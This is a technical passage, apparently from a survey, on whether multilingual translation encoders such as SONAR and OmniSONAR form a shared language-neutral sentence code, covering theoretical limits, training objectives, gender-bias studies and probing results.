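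Pushing the sentence vectors of different languages together too hard can destroy their content. In *From bilingual to multilingual Neural-based Machine Translation by Incremental Training*, Escolano, Costa-jussà and Fonollosa (2019) used separate encoders and added similar distance terms. All the sentences ended up in the same small region, and the decoder wrote fluent text that ignored the input. They avoided this by requiring only that the entries of the two codes rise and fall together, rather than be equal. Later encoders that align sentence vectors avoid the collapse by also pushing unrelated sentences apart.

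### Independent of the input language, but not of the output language

Researchers continued to disagree about how an ordinary multilingual encoder groups sentences. Some used t-SNE and found sentences grouped by meaning across languages, while others used SVCCA and found them grouped by output language. Qu, Ding and Watanabe showed in *Languages Transferred Within the Encoder* (2024, revised 2025) that both findings could be right.

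To get a standard for how a language such as German is represented inside the network, the researchers had it translate German into German. The network had never trained on this task but did it well, scoring 61.04 BLEU, against 36.63 for English to German. When an English sentence was translated into German, the encoder's states grew more similar in higher layers to those for the German sentence translated into German. In the top layers, the states depended more on the output language than on the input language. Within the region for each output language, words from different input languages clustered by meaning.

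So the encoder does bring different input languages together, but where it places them depends on the output language. An interlingua has to be independent of both. Qu and colleagues found something closer to a plan for the German sentence, which the encoder can produce from any input language. This also explains why English states diverged in the network with 103 languages.

For zero-shot pairs, the states failed to reach the right region and stayed mixed together around the region for English output. Qu and colleagues corrected this, and improved zero-shot translation, by adding a learned vector for the output language near the top of the encoder and training the decoder to keep its languages apart. Their method made the codes more language-specific, whereas Arivazhagan and colleagues had improved translation by making them less so. The two methods are compatible, because Arivazhagan's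 removes traces of the input language and Qu's strengthens the signal for the output language. Together they show that good zero-shot translation requires the decoder to receive the kind of code it was trained on, whatever the input language, and that this code need not be neutral.

Some pairs of input languages produce much more similar vectors than others. Stap and colleagues compared context vectors for the same English output in a network trained on 59 languages. The average cosine similarity was 0.86 for French and Portuguese input and 0.78 for French and Greek. Languages with little data gained most from joint training when their vectors resembled those of languages the network translated well. Bosnian gained 20.1 BLEU points, while Tamil, which had no such close partner, gained 3.6. A measure combining similarity with the partner languages' translation scores correlated with the gains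 at 0.77, but it was unreliable for individual languages. Galician gained 16.8 points and Finnish 3.8, although their values on the measure were almost equal.

Large language models now do much translation work, and they too benefit from learning more languages. Stap (2025), in *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation*, trained language models further on translation and tested them in 132 directions. Models trained on the widest range of languages did best, even on pairs for which other models were specially trained, though the benefit eventually levelled off.

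*Efficient One-to-Many Translation with Joint Multi-Stream Diffusion* (September 2026) isolates the effect of a shared code better than most comparisons do. It attaches the same kind of decoder to three ready-made encoders and trains it on English input. All three versions translate English about equally well. Given Spanish input, the version with LaBSE, an encoder trained to align sentence vectors across languages, scores near 28 BLEU, while those with the general-purpose encoders XLM-R and mBERT score near 13 and 10. Translation quality on the trained pairs therefore gives almost no indication of whether the code is shared.

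The most detailed recent measurements concern single words. Mathewson (2026), in *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation*, gave a small version of Meta's translator NLLB-200 the words for 101 basic concepts, such as "water" and "dog", in 135 languages. NLLB's encoder receives a marker for the input language and none for the output language, so it can't prepare for a particular output. Mathewson split each word's vector into parts:

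vector = overall average + concept part + language part + remainder

The concept part is the same in every language, and the language part is the same for every concept. For words on their own, the concept part accounted for 44.7 percent of the variation, the language part for 25.7 percent and the remainder for 29.6 percent. In the raw vectors, different concepts were on average only 1.15 times as far apart as translations of the same concept, compared with 1.01 for shuffled labels. Subtracting the language part raised the ratio to 2.46, and it helped even more for languages with different scripts. The language part resembles the constant offset that Mullov found, but here it is large enough to hide most of the agreement between languages when raw distances are compared.

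When Mathewson put each foreign word into the same English sentence, "I saw a … near the river", the language part shrank to 3.8 percent. Some of the agreement that makes the code look almost neutral must come from the surrounding English words, because attention mixes their information into the foreign word's vector.

The remainder depends on both the concept and the language, so no single offset can remove it. It stayed near 30 percent with or without the English sentence. Some of it has uninteresting causes, such as rare words like "louse" and ambiguous English words like "bark". Words for people had the most similar vectors across languages, with an average cosine of 0.77 after a correction for directions that all the vectors share. The average was lowest, at 0.45, for pronouns and words such as "this". Many languages have two words for "we", one that includes the listener and one that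 doesn't, and a translator that gave both the same code as the English word would lose the difference.

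## What a shared code must keep and what it cannot share

Some languages have two words for "we" where English has one, and many languages differ in similar ways. A French speaker addressing one person has to choose between *tu* and the more formal *vous*, while an English speaker uses "you". Turkish has a single pronoun, *o*, for "he", "she" and "it". Siewierska's *Gender Distinctions in Independent Personal Pronouns* lists 254 languages whose personal pronouns don't mark gender and 124 whose pronouns do.

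Turkish grammar also requires speakers to indicate their evidence for a past event, while English speakers can add "apparently" but don't have to. *Gitti* and *gitmiş* both mean "went". *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish* (2026) explains that the first ending goes with direct evidence or a stronger commitment, and the second with something the speaker inferred or heard from others. Linguists call this evidentiality, and de Haan's *Semantic Distinctions of Evidentiality* found grammatical markers of it in 237 of 418 languages.

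In *Linguistic Aspects*, the linguist Roman Jakobson called "equivalence in difference" the cardinal problem of language. In a passage quoted on the LINGUIST List, he wrote that languages differ in "what they must convey and not in what they may convey". An accurate Russian translation of his example, "I hired a worker", has to specify whether the speaker completed the hiring and whether the worker was a man or a woman.

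### Why translations can't all have the same vector

"He came" translates into Turkish as *o geldi*, which can also translate as "she came". If translations always had exactly the same vector, all three sentences would share one vector, and no decoder could distinguish "he came" from "she came". Taken strictly, the shared-code claim therefore contradicts the content claim.

Allowing translations to have *nearly* the same vector helps only a little. By the triangle inequality, the distance between two points is at most the sum of their distances to any third point. If translations are at most 0.1 apart, "he came" and "she came" are at most 0.2 apart, because they share a translation in languages without gendered pronouns. The encoder has to fit every distinction that some language ignores into gaps of this size.

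One kind of neutral code would omit every distinction that at least one language leaves open. Translations could then share a vector, but the code would not carry the gender of "she came" into French *elle est venue*, although both languages express it. Another kind would record every distinction that any language requires, with "not stated" as a possible value. This code would preserve all these distinctions, but Turkish *o geldi* and "she came" would get different vectors because only the English states a gender.

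The second kind of code also grows quickly. "You came" has six French translations, because the speaker may be addressing one person familiarly, one person politely or several people, and the participle can be masculine or feminine. Turkish has two endings for evidence, which doubles the number to twelve. If each of the three distinctions can also be "not stated", the code needs 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 versions of this short sentence.

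Some parts of meaning are easier to share across languages than others. *Mapping Semantic & Syntactic Relationships with Geometric Rotation* (2025) examined how negating a sentence, making it conditional or making it more polite changes its vector, and whether a change learned in one language works in another. Negation and conditionality transferred well, but politeness transferred less reliably, probably because its forms depend more on language and culture.

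### How decoders guess

No code can supply information that the source text lacks. If *o geldi* appears without context and the person is equally likely to be a man or a woman, a decoder that has to write "he" or "she" will be wrong half the time, however good the encoder is.

In *Translate With Care*, Zahraei and Emami (2025) tested what machine translators do in this position, using many sentences from six languages without gendered pronouns. They chose cases where a stereotype might influence the choice of pronoun. One Turkish example says that Sally and Adam are rivals and that *o* ("he" or "she") runs faster. Google Translate, GPT-4 and two open translation models all wrote "He runs faster". Across the test sentences, Google Translate wrote "he" 75 percent of the time and "she" 19 percent. The 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote "he" 60 percent of the time and "she" 22 percent.

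Other sentences contained a clue, for example that Isabella loves sports, Ali loves music, and one of them wants to become a professional athlete. GPT-4 chose the right pronoun in 89 percent of these cases and Google Translate in 55 percent. A translator can therefore sometimes infer what the grammar leaves out, but this takes reasoning about the whole text. A decoder can also avoid choosing between "he" and "she". After further training, one of the open models wrote sentences such as "One runs faster" in 93 percent of the ambiguous cases, but the English was awkward and the model scored slightly lower on ordinary text.

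Newer systems still supply a gender when the source gives none, and they don't always choose the more likely one. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez, 2026) tested 15 systems, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 1,827 Basque sentences that mention occupations. Basque has no grammatical gender, but Spanish and French usually require a masculine or feminine form. All the systems favoured the masculine. In the Basque Country, 96.5 percent of housekeepers are women, yet the systems used masculine forms for them over 20 times as often as the share of men in the job would predict. A decoder that chose the more likely sex would have used the feminine. This is partly because the masculine is the default in Spanish and French, so the systems may be following that convention rather than guessing the person's sex.

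Much of this preference comes from the decoder. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) removed the encoder's information from speech translation systems, and the decoders still favoured masculine forms. The preference can override the source text. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* (2025), a set of open translators produced only masculine words for "mechanic" when the English pronoun was ambiguous, and in Russian they did so even when the pronoun was "she". *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026) found that post-training, such as training a model to follow instructions, reduced the model's masculine default and improved its use of context.

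The sentence vectors themselves may also favor the masculine. The English sentence "I'm a handicapped person" states no gender, so Costa-jussà, Andrews and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Holistic Bias*, argued that its vector should be equally close to those of *je suis handicapé* (masculine) and *je suis handicapée* (feminine). They tested two multilingual encoders on such sentences in 24 languages. With Meta's LASER, the masculine translation was significantly closer to the English in 18 languages; with LaBSE, the difference was significant in 20. The average differences in cosine were small, at most 0.04 for LASER and 0.09 for LaBSE. They may also be partly justified, because the sentences included "I have friends who are …", and in many languages the masculine plural also covers mixed groups, so it matches the English better than the feminine does.

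### When two languages talk about different things

A shared code can fail even if every sentence has a perfect translation. In *On Learning Language-Invariant Representations for Universal Machine Translation*, Zhao, Hu and Risteski (2020) proved a limit on such codes that depends on what people say in each language, not on grammar.

Suppose one system translates both German and Sinhala into English, and its decoder receives nothing but the encoder's code. The English translations in the German training data have some distribution P0, which gives the share of each English sentence. Those in the Sinhala data have a distribution P1. The theorem measures how different two distributions are by their total variation distance:

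TV(P0, P1) = ½ Σ |P0(y) − P1(y)|

The sum runs over all English sentences y. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no sentence in common. Let ε be the same kind of distance between the codes for German sentences and the codes for Sinhala sentences. Let Err0 be the share of German sentences that the system translates wrongly, and Err1 the share of Sinhala sentences. Then, whatever the decoder,

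Err0 + Err1 ≥ TV(P0, P1) − ε

To prove this, let Q0 and Q1 be the distributions of the English sentences that the decoder actually writes for German and Sinhala input. Since its output differs from the right translation for only a share Err0 of the German sentences, TV(P0, Q0) is at most Err0. In the same way, TV(P1, Q1) is at most Err1. One decoder processes both sets of codes, and it can't make their distributions more different than they already are, so TV(Q0, Q1) is at most ε. The triangle inequality then gives

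TV(P0, P1) ≤ TV(P0, Q0) + TV(Q0, Q1) + TV(Q1, P1) ≤ Err0 + ε + Err1

and subtracting ε from both sides gives the theorem.

Suppose the data contain only three English sentences. The German texts cover a range of subjects, while most of the Sinhala texts are about sport.

| English translation | Share in the German data | Share in the Sinhala data |
|---|---|---|
| prices rose | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| the team won | 0.2 | 0.8 |
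| it rained | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The distance between the two distributions is ½ × (0.4 + 0.6 + 0.2) = 0.6. If the codes for both languages have the same distribution, ε is 0 and the two error rates add up to at least 0.6. The system must therefore have an error rate of at least 30 percent in one of the languages.

To see where the errors come from, we number the codes 1, 2 and 3 in the order of the table. If the system translates German perfectly, code 2 ("the team won") makes up 20 percent of the German codes, so it must also make up 20 percent of the Sinhala codes. But 80 percent of the Sinhala sentences report a win. The remaining wins, 60 percent of all Sinhala sentences, have to take code 1 or 3, and the decoder translates them as sentences about rising prices or rain.

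A sensible encoder would instead assign code 2 to every sentence about a win, in either language. The system would then make no mistakes, and translations would have identical vectors. The two distributions of codes would be 0.6 apart, because the texts are about different things, and the lower bound would be 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out giving true translations the same vector, as the shared-code claim requires.

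The theorem does count against training an encoder to make the codes of different languages statistically indistinguishable when their texts have different content. Yet one of the two methods that Arivazhagan and colleagues used had this aim and improved zero-shot translation. This is consistent with the theorem, because the bound is low if the texts have similar content or if training makes the codes only partly indistinguishable.

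The measure of distance also makes the theorem's bound easy to avoid in practice. Suppose every German vector has an extra entry of 0 and every Sinhala vector an extra entry of 0.001. No German vector then equals a Sinhala one, so ε is 1 and the bound disappears, even though the vectors of translations are almost identical. Real encoders often leave traces of the input language, as Mullov's probes showed. A decoder may be unable to use such a tiny difference, but the theorem doesn't account for that.

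In their blog post *On learning language-invariant representations for universal machine translation*, Zhao and Risteski (2020) used the result to explain why a translator for 103 languages did better than separate systems on languages with little data but worse on those with plenty. Competition for the network's limited number of weights could have the same effect. Kudugunta and colleagues also found the languages in a similar translator far from perfectly aligned, so it isn't clear that ε was small enough for the theorem to matter. Under the theorem, any translation that differs from the reference also counts as wrong, and Zhao and Risteski left open whether a similar limit applies to BLEU.

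The paper describes two ways around the limit. The decoder could have access to the input sentence as well as the shared code, for example through attention. Or the texts in different languages could come from the same range of meanings, which the paper assumes for its positive result.

### Learning every pair from a few

For this result, Zhao and colleagues assumed that every sentence begins as a point in a common space of meanings, and that these points have the same distribution in every language. Each language has its own decoder, which turns a point into a sentence, and its own encoder, which turns the sentence back into the point. Both sets of texts then express the same range of meanings, so P0 and P1 are equal, and the lower bound is 0 even for a perfectly shared code.

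The theorem also assumes that the encoders are invertible and smooth, and that there is enough training data for each pair of languages the system learns. The trained pairs must connect all the languages, either directly or through other languages. Under these conditions, the translation error between any two languages is at most a constant times the sum of the errors along a path of trained pairs connecting them.

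Invertibility explains why this works. Suppose the system translates correctly from Portuguese into English. If the English decoder exactly undoes the English encoder, the Portuguese sentence must have the same code as its English translation. If the system also translates correctly between English and Spanish, the Spanish translation has that code too, even though the system was never trained on Portuguese sentences paired with Spanish ones. Small errors at each step can add up, which is why the bound contains a sum.

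Ten languages form 45 pairs, but nine trained pairs are enough to connect them. If all nine include English, no path is longer than two steps. If the languages form a chain, the longest path has nine steps. With an error of 0.01 for each trained pair, the bound is proportional to 0.02 in the first arrangement and 0.09 in the second.

Each decoder must undo its own encoder. This helps explain why the multilingual systems from Helsinki and Amazon could not translate between language pairs they had not been trained on until they had also learned to reproduce each sentence in its own language.

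But natural languages are not fully invertible. In the imagined space of meanings, "he came" and "she came" are different points, but both are *o geldi* in Turkish, so no encoder can recover the original point from that sentence. Zhao and colleagues also extended their model to randomized encoders and decoders, but randomness cannot restore the missing gender either.

The same problem arises between French and German when a system is trained only on language pairs that include English. French *tu* and German *du* are familiar, while *vous* and *Sie* are polite. The French encoder can drop this distinction, just as an encoder trained only to translate into French can drop the one between "his book" and "her book". The German decoder then has to guess between *du* and *Sie*, even though the French sentence marked the distinction.

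## One vector for thousands of languages

After 2015 most translation networks used attention, but a few researchers, many of them at Facebook (now Meta), kept the bottleneck because they wanted to compare sentences as well as translate them. If every sentence has a single vector, a program can search a large collection of web pages for sentences in different languages that have the same meaning, and these pairs can help train translation networks. Networks with a bottleneck also allow a direct test of the shared-code claim.

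### Six encoders and six decoders

In *Learning Joint Multilingual Sentence Representations with Neural Machine Translation*, Schwenk and Douze (2017) used United Nations documents in English, French, Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Chinese. Their design was close to the one Hinton had described on Reddit, with one encoder and one decoder per language and a bottleneck between them. They needed the decoders only for training and discarded them afterward.

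If training alternates between language pairs, with English to French in one batch and Russian to Arabic in the next, each pair can develop its own code. Having all the encoders serve the same decoder pushes them towards a common code, but then the decoder's language has no encoder. Schwenk and Douze therefore also trained the system to translate each sentence into all five other languages at once, and changed the input language from batch to batch, so that any two encoders had decoders in common.

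They introduced a search test to measure the result. For example, the program compares the vector of a French sentence with those of 4,000 Russian sentences and counts an error if the nearest one isn't the translation. The share of errors is called the cross-lingual retrieval error, later known as xsim. The best system, which formed the sentence vector by keeping the highest value of each entry across the words, averaged 1.20 percent over all pairs of the six languages. Using the encoder's last state as the sentence vector, as the 2014 Google translator did, gave an average of 2.59 percent.

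Nothing in the training formula compared vectors from different languages, so the agreement was a by-product of learning to translate. This supports Hinton's expectation better than the results from systems with attention, where ordinary training left the languages some way apart. But the test was fairly easy, because the vector for a sentence about fishing quotas only has to be closer to its translation's vector than to those of thousands of sentences on mostly unrelated subjects.

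Retrieval error can also be zero even if the vectors cluster by language, because all the candidates in a search are in one language. For example, a vector's first two entries might stand for rain and snow, and its third might mark the language. English "it rained" is (1, 0, 0) and "it snowed" is (0, 1, 0), while their Turkish translations are (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 2). The Turkish sentence about rain has a cosine of 0.45 with its English translation and 0 with the English sentence about snow, so a search among the English sentences succeeds. Its cosine with the Turkish sentence about snow is higher, at 0.8, but that sentence isn't among the candidates.

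### LASER and SONAR

In 2018 Mikel Artetxe and Holger Schwenk extended the approach to 93 languages with LASER. A single encoder converted sentences from every language into vectors of 1,024 numbers, without a marker for the input language. A decoder then used each vector to generate a translation in English or Spanish. LASER's training objective still had no term for the distance between the vectors of translated sentences.

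That changed with *SONAR* (2023), in which Paul-Ambroise Duquenne, Schwenk and Benoît Sagot presented an encoder for 200 languages that also represents each sentence with 1,024 numbers. According to *Text Simplification with Sentence Embeddings* (2025), SONAR is a transformer that started from the weights of a translation model. It was trained to translate through the sentence vector, restore damaged sentences, and keep the squared distance between the vectors of translations small.

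The second and third objectives can conflict. A French sentence can be restored from its vector only if the vector shows whether the sentence used *tu* or *vous*, but the distance term pulls the vectors for both versions towards that of the same English sentence with "you". The training formula therefore puts the content claim and the shared-code claim in tension, and the weights on the objectives determine the balance between them.

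Another weakness of squared distance is that an encoder can reduce it just by shrinking its vectors. Halving every vector cuts every squared distance to a quarter, but it changes no cosine and brings no sentence closer to its translation relative to the others. SONAR seems to have shrunk its vectors to some extent. Janeiro, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026), in *Omnilingual SONAR*, found that the entries of SONAR's vectors had a standard deviation of only 0.007, compared with 0.036 for its successor.

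### How OmniSONAR learns its first 200 languages

The successor, OmniSONAR, covers 4,200 language varieties and again uses 1,024 numbers per sentence. Its encoder has 1.5 billion weights and its decoder 1.8 billion. Both started as copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model from Meta. Llama processes each word using only the words before it as context, but Janeiro and colleagues removed this restriction from the encoder. They also put a marker in front of each sentence. The encoder's output at the marker, reduced to 1,024 numbers, is the sentence vector.

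Training begins with ordinary translation in more than 5,000 directions among 200 languages, and the decoder has access to every encoder state. In the second stage, the decoder receives only the sentence vector. The translation loss is the one from 2014, the negative logarithm of the probability that the decoder assigns to the human translation. From this stage on, the foundational encoder is trained only on translation into English.

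The second stage adds contrastive training, which pulls the vectors of translations together and pushes other sentences' vectors away. For a sentence x, its English translation y and other English sentences n from the same batch, the loss is

loss = −log [ e^(s(x,y) − m) / ( e^(s(x,y) − m) + Σ e^s(x,n) ) ]

The score s is 100 times the cosine of the two vectors. The margin m, set to 0.3, lowers the true translation's score slightly, so the translation has to match a little better to score above the other candidates. The fraction is the probability of picking the true translation if candidates with higher scores were more likely to be picked.

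Take the French sentence *il a plu* and three English candidates.

| English sentence | Cosine with *il a plu* | Score |
|---|---|---|
| it rained | 0.80 | 80 − 0.3 = 79.7 |
| it snowed | 0.78 | 78 |
| prices rose | 0.20 | 20 |

Dividing the numerator and denominator by e^79.7 gives a fraction of 1 / (1 + e^−1.7 + e^−59.7), or 0.85, and a loss of 0.17. If the cosine for "it snowed" rises to 0.82, the fraction drops to 0.09 and the loss rises to 2.40. If it falls to 0.70, the loss is practically zero. The sentence about prices has a negligible effect in each case, so nearly all of the correction goes to the closest rivals.

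Subtracting 0.3 from all three cosines would leave the loss unchanged. The formula rewards an encoder for placing the translation nearer than the other candidates, however far away it is. In the example with the language marker in the third entry, removing the marker would barely lower the contrastive loss.

A batch may contain a second sentence that means the same as x, and pushing it away from x would be a mistake. Janeiro and colleagues used the older SONAR encoder to filter out any candidate at least half as similar to x as the true translation was. This probably also removes many sentences that would be useful to push away, such as "it snowed".

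The third stage adds incorrect sentences that are harder to tell from the correct translation. The team had a larger Llama model write up to five altered versions of each English sentence, changing a negation, an adjective, a name, a pronoun or a number. For "It was carrying a special mission unit", these included "It was not carrying a special mission unit" and "It was carrying 12 special mission units". A separate contrastive term, with no margin, scores the translation against only these altered versions.

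Some of the near-misses mean nearly the same as the original sentence. The published examples for "Tonight will be long" include "Tonight will not be short", and one of those for "You got the archaeologist and the psychologist wrong" is "You did not get the archaeologist and the psychologist right". Training pushes such sentences away from the original. If this happens often, the vectors will separate sentences that differ mainly in wording, which a thought vector should not do.

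### How the other languages join

For the remaining languages there was too little text to repeat all this. Janeiro and colleagues instead froze the finished encoder as a teacher and trained a copy, the student, to match it. Given a sentence in a new language and its Spanish translation, for example, the teacher encodes the Spanish, and the student learns to give the new sentence the same vector. The loss for a new language is

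loss = contrastive loss + 0.1 × |student's vector − teacher's vector|²

The contrastive part trains the student to put its vector closer to the teacher's vector for the translation than to any other teacher vector in the batch, and the second part keeps the student's vector near the teacher's. The student also continues to train on the original 200 languages, with a larger weight on the second part. For English, it trains only on sentences paired with themselves, "to preserve its central position in the semantic space". This stage took about a day on 48 graphics processors.

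Most of the new languages have little text apart from the Bible. The Bible translations in the data typically have about 7,000 verses, and Janeiro and colleagues paired each verse with its counterpart in five major languages, giving about 35,000 examples. When they sorted the languages into six groups by family, the median language in every group had 34,000 or 35,000 examples, so the Bible was probably almost the only source for a typical new language.

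### Finding the translation

A harder version of the retrieval test, xsim++, adds English sentences that nearly match the correct translation to the candidates. The table shows the percentage of sentences for which each encoder picked the wrong English translation. LaBSE is an older aligned encoder from Google, and Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B is a general-purpose encoder that Alibaba built on a language model.

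| Encoder | 201 languages | 201 languages, near-misses added | 1,560 languages, Bible verses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 27.0 | 71.1 | 85.4 |
| LaBSE | 10.2 | 36.3 | 80.3 |
| SONAR | 1.4 | 15.3 | 68.7 |
| OmniSONAR | 0.7 | 6.1 | 3.9 |

Schwenk and Douze's test would hardly separate SONAR from OmniSONAR on the 201 languages, because both make almost no errors without near-misses. With near-misses, OmniSONAR makes fewer than half as many errors as SONAR. OmniSONAR's training closely resembles this test, because the instructions for writing its training near-misses specified the same kinds of change that xsim++ uses. But practice on near-misses accounts for only part of the improvement. Janeiro and colleagues added the components of the training one at a time in shorter runs.

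| Training | Error | Error, near-misses added |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, decoder sees every encoder state | 7.74 | 51.55 |
| Then contrastive training | 0.71 | 16.23 |
| Contrastive training plus translation through the bottleneck | 0.65 | 8.95 |
| Near-misses added to the training | 0.76 | 7.06 |

Most of the alignment between languages comes from contrastive training. Adding translation through the bottleneck hardly changes the ordinary error but nearly halves the error on near-misses. This makes sense because the decoder needs a vector that contains details like "not" or "12" to write them, whereas the contrastive loss rewards including them only when they help distinguish a sentence from the others it is compared with. None of the runs used translation through the bottleneck without an alignment term, so we can't tell from them how well Hinton's recipe alone would work with 200 languages.

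OmniSONAR translates better than SONAR, and its cosines also agree better with people's ratings of how similar two sentences are, with a correlation of 0.82 against 0.71. So the conflict that Cífka and Bojar found between translation quality and meaning can evidently be avoided if a network's training rewards both.

The fall in error from 68.7 to 3.9 on the Bible may overstate how well OmniSONAR handles everyday text in small languages. SONAR had never seen most of these languages, and neither had OmniSONAR before its final expansion, when its error was 59.4. The test verses come from the second half of the Gospel of John, while the training data include the other books of the Bible in the same languages, with many of the same names and phrases. BOUQuET is probably a better guide, since it has several kinds of text in 177 languages, about 40 percent of which were outside the original 200.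 OmniSONAR's error there was 16.4 percent, compared with 32.2 for SONAR, which is still a large improvement.

Averages also hide how much the languages differ. With near-misses included, OmniSONAR's error is 1 percent for Welsh and 2.4 percent for Turkish. For Central Kanuri, a language of the Lake Chad region, it is 20 percent in the Latin script and 78 percent in the Arabic script. Changing the script doesn't change a sentence's meaning, so the vector depends on more than meaning when the encoder handles a script badly.

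Janeiro and colleagues tested whether the encoder can handle a language it has never seen by training versions on progressively more languages. When they started with the languages that had the most text, the error on an unseen group with very little text fell from about 60 to 40 percent. When they added whole language families at a time, so that the unseen languages had no relatives in the training data, the error fell by only 2 to 5 points. The encoder relies on related languages to handle an unfamiliar one, presumably because they share words and grammar, and a common space of meanings helps little without them.

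### A whole sentence from 1,024 numbers

In 2014 Cho and colleagues suspected that a fixed-length vector could not hold a long sentence. Their vector had 1,000 numbers. OmniSONAR's has 1,024, and its decoder still receives nothing else from the input. The table compares its translations into English with those of other systems. NLLB is Meta's translation model with attention, while Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3.3 are language models. The first measure, chrF++, scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short sequences of characters and words it shares with a human reference. The second, xCOMET, is a score from a neural network trained on human judgements of translations, and 1 is the best possible.

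| System | 200 languages, chrF++ | 200 languages, xCOMET | 1,560 languages, Bible, chrF++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SONAR | 52.9 | 0.817 | 18.7 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion weights | 51.0 | 0.758 | 26.2 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion weights | 52.4 | 0.778 | 26.3 |
| NLLB, 3 billion weights | 55.8 | 0.849 | 24.3 |
| OmniSONAR | 55.4 | 0.878 | 41.3 |

OmniSONAR matches NLLB on one measure and beats it on the other, even though NLLB has access to every word of the source sentence. The models are about the same size, with 3.3 billion weights in OmniSONAR's encoder and decoder combined. So one vector can hold enough information for good translation, contrary to the old view and consistent with the capacity estimates based on Kuratov's experiments.

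The comparison doesn't show that the bottleneck is better than attention. Unlike NLLB, OmniSONAR started from the weights of a language model, and part of its first-stage training data was NLLB's own translations. In the shorter training runs, starting from Llama instead of random weights raised chrF++ from 36.6 to 42.7 in the first stage, before the bottleneck was added. A decoder that began as a language model also contributes fluent English of its own, which may help explain why OmniSONAR's lead appears in xCOMET. The comparison also leaves out the largest commercial models.

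### Is it one code?

Retrieval is too limited a test to settle this. A decoder provides a stricter one, since it works only if the vectors are in the positions it learned to read. Janeiro and colleagues took the original decoder, which was trained on 200 languages, and gave it the vectors of Bible verses in 1,560 languages. Without further training, it translated them into English with a chrF++ score of 37.7. The decoder had never received vectors from most of these languages, so its success is the kind of result we would expect if the shared-code claim were true.

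One of their experiments shows how different the two tests are. When they dropped the distance term for the original 200 languages, the retrieval error with near-misses barely changed, going from 5.6 to 5.5 percent. But the old decoder's chrF++ score fell from 56.0 to 31.0. The vectors still had the right neighbours, but had moved to positions that the decoder could no longer translate properly. A low retrieval error is therefore weak evidence that two encoders use the same code.

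Experiments with speech give similar support. Another encoder learned to turn recordings in 177 languages into the text encoder's vectors for their transcripts. The text decoder, which had never received a vector made from speech, translated recordings in 101 languages into English with a BLEU score of 21.4. SeamlessM4T, a system trained to translate speech, scored 22.0.

A classifier trained on one language's vectors can also work on other languages. Janeiro and colleagues trained one on French vectors to recognise a sentence's topic, such as sport or politics, and applied it unchanged to 199 other languages. It kept 99.4 percent of its French accuracy, compared with 92.3 percent for a classifier using SONAR vectors and 80.6 percent for one using LaBSE vectors. Topic is a coarse property, though, so this test is easier than the decoder's.

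These results make it unlikely that large, language-specific shifts separate the vectors, but smaller traces of each language may remain. During training, each sentence usually came with the name of its language. Withholding the name raises OmniSONAR's near-miss error only from 6.1 to 6.4 percent, so the encoder works almost as well without it. The retrieval scores don't show whether a probe could identify the language from the vector, as Mullov's could from context vectors.

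The code is centered on English. Training pulled other languages' vectors toward the English ones, and the reported searches and translations all go into English. The Turkish and Quechua vectors for a sentence may each be close to the English vector but farther from each other. We would need to test searches and translations between such pairs of languages to know how much is lost.

In *FLiP*, Kesiraju, Yusuf and colleagues (2026), who work outside Meta, examined this kind of bias. Their probe multiplies a sentence vector by a table of weights to get a score for each of 100,000 words. If the sentence contains eight of these words, they take the eight with the highest scores, and the probe's accuracy is the share that appear in the sentence. Accuracy was 77 percent for English sentences encoded by SONAR. The researchers then trained other probes, each on sentence vectors from two languages.

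| Language paired with English | English words from English vectors | English words from the other language's vectors | The other language's words from its own vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 69.4 | 55.0 | 54.1 |
| Hindi | 66.9 | 56.7 | 55.5 |
| Bengali | 73.8 | 54.1 | 37.0 |
| Tamil | 69.0 | 48.7 | 19.5 |

If translations had identical vectors, the first two columns would be equal. Free translation explains some of the gap, because the same Tamil word can be translated as "buy" or "purchase". But the vectors also seem to match less well for languages distant from English. When a probe trained only on English vectors was applied to another language, its score fell by less than 6 points for German and French, and by between 15 and 36 for Bengali, Hindi, Tamil and Telugu.

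The last column is odder, because the probe recovered English words from the vectors of Tamil sentences far more often than Tamil ones. Kesiraju and colleagues conclude that SONAR represents concepts best in English. Another possible explanation is that Tamil words take many endings, which makes each form rarer and harder for a probe to learn. For German and Hindi, whose words vary less, the last two columns are almost equal. The probe also recovered English words more often than German ones from LaBSE and Google's Gemini embeddings.

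### What the vectors get wrong

A probe that identifies words ignores their order, so its success doesn't show that the vector records who did what. We learn more from the retrieval mistakes. In one Portuguese test sentence, engineers estimate that 15 cm of rain could break some damaged levees. The correct English translation says 6 inches, but OmniSONAR picked a near-miss that says "15 inches". Janeiro and colleagues noticed several mistakes involving units and attribute them to the near-misses used in training, which they say taught the encoder to match the numbers themselves.

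Someone who had grasped the thought would know that 15 cm of rain is about 6 inches, and that 15 inches is far more. The vector evidently preserves the numeral 15 better than the amount of rain. Training against wrong numbers made the encoder better at handling numbers as text but apparently worse at treating them as quantities.

SONAR's wrong matches differ from the original sentence in what they assert. It matched a sentence saying that an infected person may infect 10 to 15 close contacts to a version with "will infect". It matched another, about an airliner that overran a runway in Mashhad and struck a wall, to an ungrammatical version saying that the month "did not saw" the accident. Another encoder, MEXMA, confused white smoke with black. OmniSONAR makes fewer errors of this sort, but its error rate across 201 languages is still 6.1 percent, or about one search in sixteen.

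Names survive fairly well in the sentence vectors, though they can be hard to find at first. Kesiraju and colleagues probed the vector of a spoken English sentence about a man born in "Brooklyn New York" and raised on Staten Island. The probe's top five words included only one of the three places, Brooklyn, along with "born", "raised", "was" and "in". Its top ten included every part of all three place names. Common words were crowding out the names, and the probe found more names when the researchers corrected for word frequency.

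Tone and politeness are less likely to survive, because all the translations in OmniSONAR's second and third training stages are into English, which does little to train the encoder to keep them. The team later trained the decoder to write in other languages but kept the encoder frozen, so the decoder could not recover distinctions that the vector had already lost. SONAR's training in restoring damaged sentences should do more to preserve such distinctions. These are predictions from the training, since neither Janeiro's nor Kesiraju's experiments tested politeness.

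### Longer than a sentence

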